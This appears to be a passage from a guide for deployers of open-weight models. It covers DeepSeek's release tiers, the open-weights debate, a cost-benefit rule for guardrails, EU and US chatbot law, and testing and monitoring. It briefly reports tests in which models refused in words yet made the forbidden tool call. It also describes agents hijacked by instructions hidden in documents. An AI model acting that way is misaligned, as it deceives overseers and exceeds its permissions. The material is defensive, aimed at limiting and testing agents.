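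Even this test may understate the risk. It removes the service's filters but leaves the trained refusals in place, and some people who download the model will use a copy without those refusals. If the unaltered model refuses a dangerous biology question, the test could record a low risk although the knowledge is still in the weights. FAR.AI's safety gap, which compares dangerous capabilities with and without the safeguards, would be the right measure here. DeepSeek could include it under its first question by measuring capability with refusals removed, but the reported requirement covers only the external filters.

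### How the tiers can move

A model's tier depends on what other companies have released. UK AISI and CAISI's exploit-development scores from July illustrate how this could work, although DeepSeek hasn't said it will use that test. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 32.2%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 for hacking if it scored 30%, L2 if it scored 50%, and L3 if it scored 80%. If another company then released an open model that scored 60%, the DeepSeek model that scored 50% would drop to L1.

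A company can reasonably argue that publishing a model adds little risk when a slightly more dangerous one is already available to everyone, and that withholding it mostly inconveniences honest users. But every company can reason the same way. Each release makes the next one look less important, so the models anyone can download keep getting more capable, even though no single company makes a large difference.

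DeepSeek seems to have anticipated this. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates will record a release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. DeepSeek also says it will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. These commitments could prevent the tiers from drifting upwards, if DeepSeek applies them to L1 models as strictly as to the rest.

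### Who decides what is safe enough

The policy has no fixed numerical limits. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek acknowledging that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and on international discussion that is still at an early stage. The red lines draw on categories from a risk framework that Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI has also tested a DeepSeek model for a fee. This doesn't make its test unreliable, but it means much of the outside scrutiny comes from one organisation.

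Expert judgment is not obviously worse than a numerical limit. A rule such as "no release above 50% on this benchmark" would soon be out of date, and a company could train its model to stay just below the limit. But outsiders can check whether a model meets a numerical limit. DeepSeek will record the safety margin of an L3 model internally and has not promised to publish the full analysis, so customers and governments may be unable to tell whether the company assessed the risk carefully or reached the conclusion that suited it.

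DeepSeek's own ethics committee has to approve the release of weights at L2 and above. The committee has at least seven members from teams including safety, legal, product and operations, and it can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, which should help. But the committee doesn't have to include anyone from outside the company, and 刘 observes that safety commitments may be hardest to keep when they conflict with commercial interests.

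DeepSeek promises more openness than most Chinese developers have shown. It says every release will come with a model card that summarizes the test results, including any from outside testers, and gives the reasons for publishing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. If DeepSeek keeps its promise, deployers will at least have published results to compare with their own.

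DeepSeek's terms of use are harder to rely on. The company says its licences and acceptable-use terms cover the harms in the policy, but it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use them for almost any purpose. DeepSeek's policies also cannot bind its competitors. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. They recommended common standards under which developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they could manage the risks.

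### The argument over open release

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a letter not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the rules are, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They also argued that open models let outsiders find and fix weaknesses that a closed company might miss.

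DeepSeek also argues in its policy that a company running a model on its own machines can keep its data there and doesn't depend on a single provider whose failure would disable everyone's defences at once. These arguments are most persuasive for organisations that closed services can't easily help, such as a hospital whose records can't leave the building or a small firm with old software that nobody else will examine.

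Hugging Face is the best example so far of a defender relying on an open-weight model. When the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable, blocked its investigation of a break-in, it turned to GLM 5.2. A programme for trusted defenders might have got it past those safeguards, but it would have had to join before the attack and would still have had to send its evidence to another company. The intruder was an OpenAI model, and keeping that model's weights private did not stop the attack.

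This is one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. GLM 5.2 was well behind the leading closed models at hacking, but it was good enough for the investigation. Hugging Face needed a model that would help, and it didn't have to be the most capable one. Its experience is therefore a good reason to keep moderately capable open models available, but a much weaker reason to publish the weights of the strongest models.

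Anthropic did not sign the letter. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models while Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones.

The companies have a good case on the narrow question of research. Researchers outside the large AI companies developed most of the safety training methods and probes described above on open models, because they needed to change the weights or read the model's internal activity. But safeguards are harder to keep in place on open models. A company with a closed model can protect all its users the same day it adopts a better method, while copies of an open model that people have already downloaded stay as they were. The people who most need restraining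 have no reason to update their copies.

The main argument for caution is that nobody can undo a release. A developer that discovers a danger after publishing the weights can only make its next model safer. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is poor evidence about more capable models, and that by the time harm is proven, it could be too late to prevent it. Mistakenly withholding weights delays researchers and defenders for some time, but the developer can still release them later.

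Some advocates of open models reply that withholding them also does permanent harm. A developer of software that removes refusals, quoted by WXXI News, argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will be able to keep their power permanently. This objection is stronger if companies withhold their best models indefinitely than if they delay release by a few months.

A delay could help defenders a great deal in cybersecurity. Security researchers told WXXI News that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage over attackers who use open ones. NIST puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, so defenders with access to those systems have roughly four months to fix the flaws they can find before a similar model is available to everyone. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly organisations install patches,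 and a hospital with old software may need much longer. A delay would help less in biology, because a vaccine can take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

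## How a deployer can decide whether to add guardrails

A guardrail is worth adding if the harm it prevents would cost more than the guardrail does, including the legitimate work it blocks. For most everyday uses, a deployer can compare the two for an average request. The guardrail pays for itself when:

rate of harmful requests × share the model would answer × share of those the guardrail stops × loss per harmful answer > running cost + false-block rate × loss per blocked request

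In this example with invented figures, an open model would answer 30% of the harmful requests it receives, and a guardrail would stop 80% of those answers. Each harmful answer costs $50 on average. The guardrail costs $0.0002 per request to run and wrongly blocks 0.5% of requests, at a loss of $0.50 each.

The right side is then 0.0002 + 0.005 × 0.50, or $0.0027. The left side is the rate of harmful requests × 0.30 × 0.80 × $50, which is $12 times the rate. The two sides are equal when the rate is 0.0027 ÷ 12 = 0.000225, or about one harmful request in 4,400. If harmful requests are more common than that, the deployer should add the guardrail.

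### Which figures matter most

Few deployers will know any of these figures precisely, so it helps to vary them one at a time and see how much the break-even rate changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate of harmful requests |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4,400 |
| Running cost is $0.002 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Model answers only 3% of harmful requests | 1 in 440 |
| Each harmful answer costs $500 | 1 in 44,000 |
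| False-block rate is 5% | 1 in 480 |
| False-block rate is 0.05% | 1 in 27,000 |

The running cost matters least. It makes up only 7% of the right side, so even a tenfold increase cuts the break-even point by less than half. The false-block rate matters far more, and both rates in the table are realistic. Arbiter wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless requests from real chatbot users, and Anthropic's second classifier system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

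Errors in the estimated loss and false-block rate can also compound. With a loss of $5 per harmful answer and a 5% false-block rate, the guardrail breaks even at one harmful request in 48. With a loss of $500 and a 0.05% false-block rate, it breaks even at about one in 270,000. A deployer can therefore rely on the rule only if its rate of harmful requests is well above or well below the break-even point for every plausible set of figures.

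It is easy to overestimate the share of harmful answers that the guardrail stops. Suppose a guardrail catches 80% of harmful requests and the model refuses 70% by itself. If the guardrail catches everything the model would have refused, it stops only 10 of the remaining 30 requests in every 100. It therefore prevents a third of the harmful answers, and the break-even rate becomes one in 1,900. Such overlap could easily happen, because models and guardrails both tend to recognise the most obviously harmful requests.

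A deployer can estimate the rate of harmful requests by having people read a random sample. If they find none in a sample of n, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). Showing that a service is below the break-even rate of one in 4,400 would therefore take a sample of about 13,000 requests with no harmful ones. To reduce the reading, a deployer can first run a cheap classifier on the sample and have people check the requests it rates most likely to be harmful, as long as they also read some of the rest.

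### Harms the rule can't price

The rule works badly for rare catastrophes. If one harmful biology answer in 10 million led to a $10 billion disaster, the average loss would be $1,000 per answer, and the guardrail in the example would break even at one harmful request in 89,000. If the chance were one in 10 billion, the average loss would be $1 and the break-even rate one in 89. Nobody can measure which of these probabilities is closer to the truth. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a calculation based on its own losses would leave out most of the damage from a disaster.

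For such harms, a deployer should set a testable limit. For example, it could require that skilled testers get accurate, usable help with a biological weapon in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Establishing this would take about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. If the service can't meet the limit, the deployer should restrict who can use it or choose another model, even if the rule favours going ahead. The limit can only cover the risk that the service adds, since the weights remain available elsewhere.

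Outsiders often bear part of the loss. If the deployer would bear only $5 of the $50 in the example, it would save money by leaving out the guardrail whenever fewer than one in 440 requests were harmful. But the guardrail would still benefit people overall as long as more than one in 4,400 were harmful, so a responsible deployer should count the full $50.

Even then, adding up losses can give the wrong answer. The rule treats 100 wrongly blocked customers, at $0.50 each, as equal to one $50 harmful answer. That is reasonable if the harmful answer reveals a discount code, but not if it encourages a teenager to self-harm. The deployer should first set a minimum level of protection against serious harms to people, then use the rule to choose between the guardrails that meet it.

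Agents need a different approach because instructions hidden in a document can hijack them even when the user is honest, and a filter on the user's request would not catch those instructions. Counting poisoned documents instead of harmful requests only partly solves this. The rate can jump as soon as an attacker finds wording that works, because the same wording will probably work again.

Limiting what a hijacked agent can do is more reliable. If an agent can pay invoices up to $10,000 and a guardrail stops 90% of hijacking attempts, the deployer could still lose an average of $1,000 per attempt. If a person had to approve any payments beyond $100 a day, a hijacker could take at most $100 a day, even if the guardrail missed every attempt. With such limits in place, the deployer knows the largest possible loss and can again use the rule to decide whether to add a detector.

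### Legal duties in the EU

The law may require safeguards whatever the result of the calculation. In the EU, a company's duties depend first on whether it is a "provider" or a "deployer" under the AI Act. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definitions. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even if only for its own use. A company that downloads an open model and builds a branded chatbot on it is therefore probably both.

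The Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. A company that builds a proprietary chatbot on open weights probably doesn't benefit from the exemption, because it hasn't released the chatbot under such a licence.

The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must make sure people know from the start of the first interaction that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated content in a form that software can detect. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a company using a model can rely on any marking the developer built into it, but has to show that the marking works. For systems already on the market in August, the marking duty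 began on 2 December.

Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if they publish it without human review. They must also inform anyone they use emotion recognition on. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Act comes closest to requiring a guardrail for ordinary systems in its new ban on AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. The ban, which also took effect on 2 December, covers providers whose systems could foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists runtime guardrails, content filters and refusal training among the possible measures. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.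 The ban matters most for models that generate images, video or audio.

Stricter rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit, won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems on the market before then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. Switching to a different open model might count as such a modification, so a company should get legal advice before switching.

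All deployers and providers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the regulation no longer requires them to ensure a particular level of understanding.

### Legal duties in the US

No federal law overrides the states' AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the main attempts to override them have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would limit some state rules for developers but preserve rules for deployers and rules that protect minors. Deployers therefore have to follow the law in each state where they have users.

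New York and California have the most detailed rules on chatbots. Since November 2025, anyone who operates an AI companion in New York has had to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect* says operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and that violations carry penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California has imposed similar duties since January 2026, although Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) notes that the law excludes many customer-service and business tools.

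New York's next law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bans chatbots from a list of behaviours with minors. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that the law covers most generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, despite its focus on "companions". The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

California's Adam's Law takes effect on the same day, but most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companies that let children use a companion chatbot will have to assess its risks before launching or substantially modifying it, prepare a crisis protocol and undergo independent audits. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Families can sue over some violations that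 cause actual harm.

From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, a new Colorado law will apply to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Its main duties for deployers, according to Mondaq, are to tell people beforehand that they use such a tool, explain any adverse outcome and offer human review on request. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

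The Colorado law dropped its predecessor's general duty of care, but the way it divides liability still matters to deployers of open models. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. If a lender uses a general-purpose open model to assess loan applications, the model's developer may therefore bear none of the liability.

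Older consumer protection laws can apply too. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke such laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

### An internal document summariser

If a firm's employees use an open model to summarise contracts and one request in 100,000 is harmful, the content filter in the example would prevent an average loss of $0.00012 per request and cost $0.0027. The firm can leave out the filter because it would cost 22 times as much as it saves.

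Hidden instructions are a bigger concern because some of the contracts come from outside the firm. If the model can't send messages, open links or change files, a successful attack can do little more than make a summary wrong. Employees should check important summaries against the contract, because the model can also make mistakes without being attacked. The firm should also restrict access to the reasoning traces, which may repeat confidential passages.

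New York's 2027 law exempts tools that a business uses only internally. In the EU, the marking duty doesn't apply to some output that stays within an organisation and behind access controls, but the organisation still has to help its employees understand AI.

### A public chatbot open to minors

On a public chatbot, one request in 100 might be harmful. The guardrail would then prevent an average loss of $0.12 per request for the same $0.0027, a strong case for adding it. If children use the chatbot, the deployer should add one even if the costs and benefits were close, and New York and California require much of the work anyway.

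An ordinary harmful-content filter won't be enough to comply with New York's 2027 law. The banned behaviours include flattering a minor, offering opinions as the chatbot's own and using personal details that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier. A filter trained to find weapons and hate speech would miss all of these. The deployer will have to limit the chatbot's memory, rewrite its instructions and test for each behaviour separately. It may also be hard to decide what counts as flattery. The Associated Press quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who questions where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

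The law exempts customer-service chatbots, but only if they can't discuss unrelated subjects. A shop that puts a general open model on its website might not qualify, because the model will also discuss subjects such as a teenager's relationships. A filter that limits the chatbot to orders and products could therefore help the shop more by qualifying it for the exemption than by blocking harmful answers.

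A notice saying that the service is for adults isn't enough either. In New York, an operator can't rely on users simply declaring that they are adults. California will require operators of companion chatbots to either determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children.

The guardrail also has to check the whole conversation, since a user may reveal a crisis gradually. When it detects one, it should refer the user to a crisis service rather than return an empty reply.

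### A coding agent with system access

A coding agent reads files and web pages that strangers may have written, and it can run commands, so hijacking and plain mistakes are the main dangers. The deployer should start with its permissions:

- Run the agent in an isolated environment, without passwords for live systems.
- Let it connect only to approved websites and software sources.
- Require a person to approve anything that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or releasing code to customers.
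- Keep a log of every command, in a place the agent can't change.

These limits restrict what the agent does rather than what it writes, so they would also have helped in the tests where models refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

A detector for hidden instructions is a useful addition, but it must very rarely raise false alarms, because they add up over a long task. When it flags something, it could pause the agent and ask the user instead of ending the task. Filtering the user's own requests for hacking content is less useful when the users are employees whose work includes fixing security flaws.

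### A biology or security team held up by refusals

False blocks can cost specialists far more than in the original example. Suppose a general-purpose guardrail blocks 30% of a security team's legitimate requests, and each block wastes $20 of someone's time. The right side of the rule then rises to about $6 per request. If the other figures stay the same, half of the team's requests would have to be harmful for the guardrail to break even.

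The team should therefore control access to the model instead of using a general content filter. The organisation can limit the model to named staff, record its use and keep it on an isolated network. Everyone else can use a filtered version. Preparing the unfiltered model in advance, as Hugging Face recommended after its break-in, leaves time to test it.

Biology needs an extra constraint because the worst possible outcome is much worse. A vaccine laboratory can remove the general filter but keep a narrow one for the few subjects that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon, and have a second qualified person review what it flags. A wrongly stopped request then delays the task instead of ending it. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, so the laboratory may have to set these rules itself.

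### Comparing the full bill

A closed service that includes safeguards may cost less than an open model plus a guardrail. A deployer should check this with current prices, because CAISI's cost comparisons changed between 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level across 13 performance benchmarks. The following spring, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

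Which model is cheaper can depend on how often a task reuses the same text. At the prices CAISI used, V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input it had recently processed and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50, respectively. A request with 10,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 of output would cost 2.4 cents on V4 Pro and 1.7 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. If the model had recently processed 9,000 of those input tokens, V4 Pro would be cheaper, at 0.9 cents compared with 1.0.

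CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so it left out money spent on failed attempts, and it did not include the cost of guardrails. The table below includes a guardrail and uses the current prices of the open DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the closed GPT-5.6 Luna. It assumes 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, traffic spread evenly over the week, a chip that costs $3 an hour and staff who cost $60 an hour.

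| Monthly cost | 1 million requests | 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash fees | $906 | $9,063 |
| Guard model on one rented H100 | $2,190 | $2,190 |
| Ten extra hours of staff time | $600 | $600 |
| **Open model with guardrail** | **$3,696** | **$11,853** |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's safeguards** | **$1,400** | **$14,000** |

With a guard model, the open model becomes cheaper at about 5.7 million requests a month. The guard model needs only about 18 hours to check a million requests, but the deployer has to pay to keep the chip available all month. A small classifier on a machine the deployer already pays for would avoid most of this cost and lower the break-even volume to about 1.2 million requests a month.

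The closed service's safeguards may not cover everything the deployer needs, such as compliance with New York's rules on flattery. If the deployer has to build its own guardrail whichever model it uses, the chip and staff costs are the same for both, and V4.1-Flash is cheaper at any volume.

These comparisons assume the models do the work equally well and write answers of the same length. They also depend on prices that can change quickly. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* points out that DeepSeek recently raised more than $7 billion, which would let it subsidise low prices while it gains customers. If DeepSeek later raised its prices, customers could move to another host, because the weights are public.

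False blocks can easily cost more than either model's fees. If a service wrongly blocks 0.5% of requests and each false block costs $0.50, the total is $2,500 per million requests. Reducing the rate to 0.05% would save $2,250, while choosing V4.1-Flash over Luna saves only $494 in fees. A deployer should therefore measure both services' false-block rates on its own requests before comparing prices.

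### What to test before launch

The deployer should test the exact setup it plans to use, including the host, reasoning setting, standing instructions and tools. CAISI began its tests of GLM-5.2 by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. It also found that leaving out Z.ai's recommended prompt lowered mathematics scores by 5–10%. A mistake like this could also affect safety results, and a deployer can check for one by reproducing some of the developer's published scores.

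The next test is for harmful answers. Public benchmarks are a reasonable start, but the deployer should also write new harmful requests that suit its own users, some open and some disguised. It should run each request with the guardrail off and on, because testing the model and guardrail separately would miss any overlap in the requests they stop. If the model answers 90 of 300 requests with the guardrail off, and the guardrail stops 72 of those, the deployer has estimates for two of the rule's inputs. The 95% Wilson interval for the share that the guardrail stops is about 71% to 87%.

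To estimate how often the guardrail blocks harmless requests, the deployer needs to test it on real ones, including any alarming-sounding requests that its users often make. Ten wrong blocks in 2,000 requests would suggest a true rate of about 0.3% to 0.9%. If one in 1,000 requests to the service is harmful, the guardrail is still worth adding under the rule at either end of that range.

Deployers should also test agents by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages. They should try each attack several times and check which tools the agent used rather than rely on its final message. They should also switch off the guardrail to see whether the permission limits still hold.

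Before turning on blocking, the deployer can run the guardrail on real traffic for a few weeks and record what it would have blocked. This shows the false-block rate without denying any user an answer. Such a trial isn't suitable for a chatbot open to minors, where the guardrail should be working from the first day.

### What to monitor afterwards

The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how many harmful requests arrive. Suppose a guardrail flags 5,800 of a million requests, and reviewers check a sample and find that 14% of the flags are correct. Then about 810 of the flagged requests are harmful. If the guardrail catches 80% of all harmful requests, the true total is about 1,000. Reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged requests, because the guardrail may catch a smaller share as people learn to avoid it.

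Users need a quick way to report requests that the guardrail blocked by mistake, and someone has to read the reports. An increase in reports may mean that the guardrail has become worse, or that a new group of customers has started asking different questions. If the model runs as an agent, the deployer should also watch for unusual tool calls, such as a payment to a new account or a connection to an unfamiliar website.

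These logs can do harm if they leak, so the deployer should limit who can read them and delete them when it no longer needs them. Some laws set their own rules for deleting or keeping data. New York's 2027 law generally requires operators to immediately delete the information they use to check ages. Adam's Law will require operators to keep some conversations for at least three years after a child seriously harms themselves.

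The deployer should repeat the main tests whenever it changes the weights, host, instructions or tools. A hosted model can also change without the deployer doing anything, as when DeepSeek redirected V4-Flash requests to V4.1-Flash. A small, fixed set of daily test requests would reveal many such changes. After detecting one, the deployer could switch off risky tools until it has rerun the full tests.
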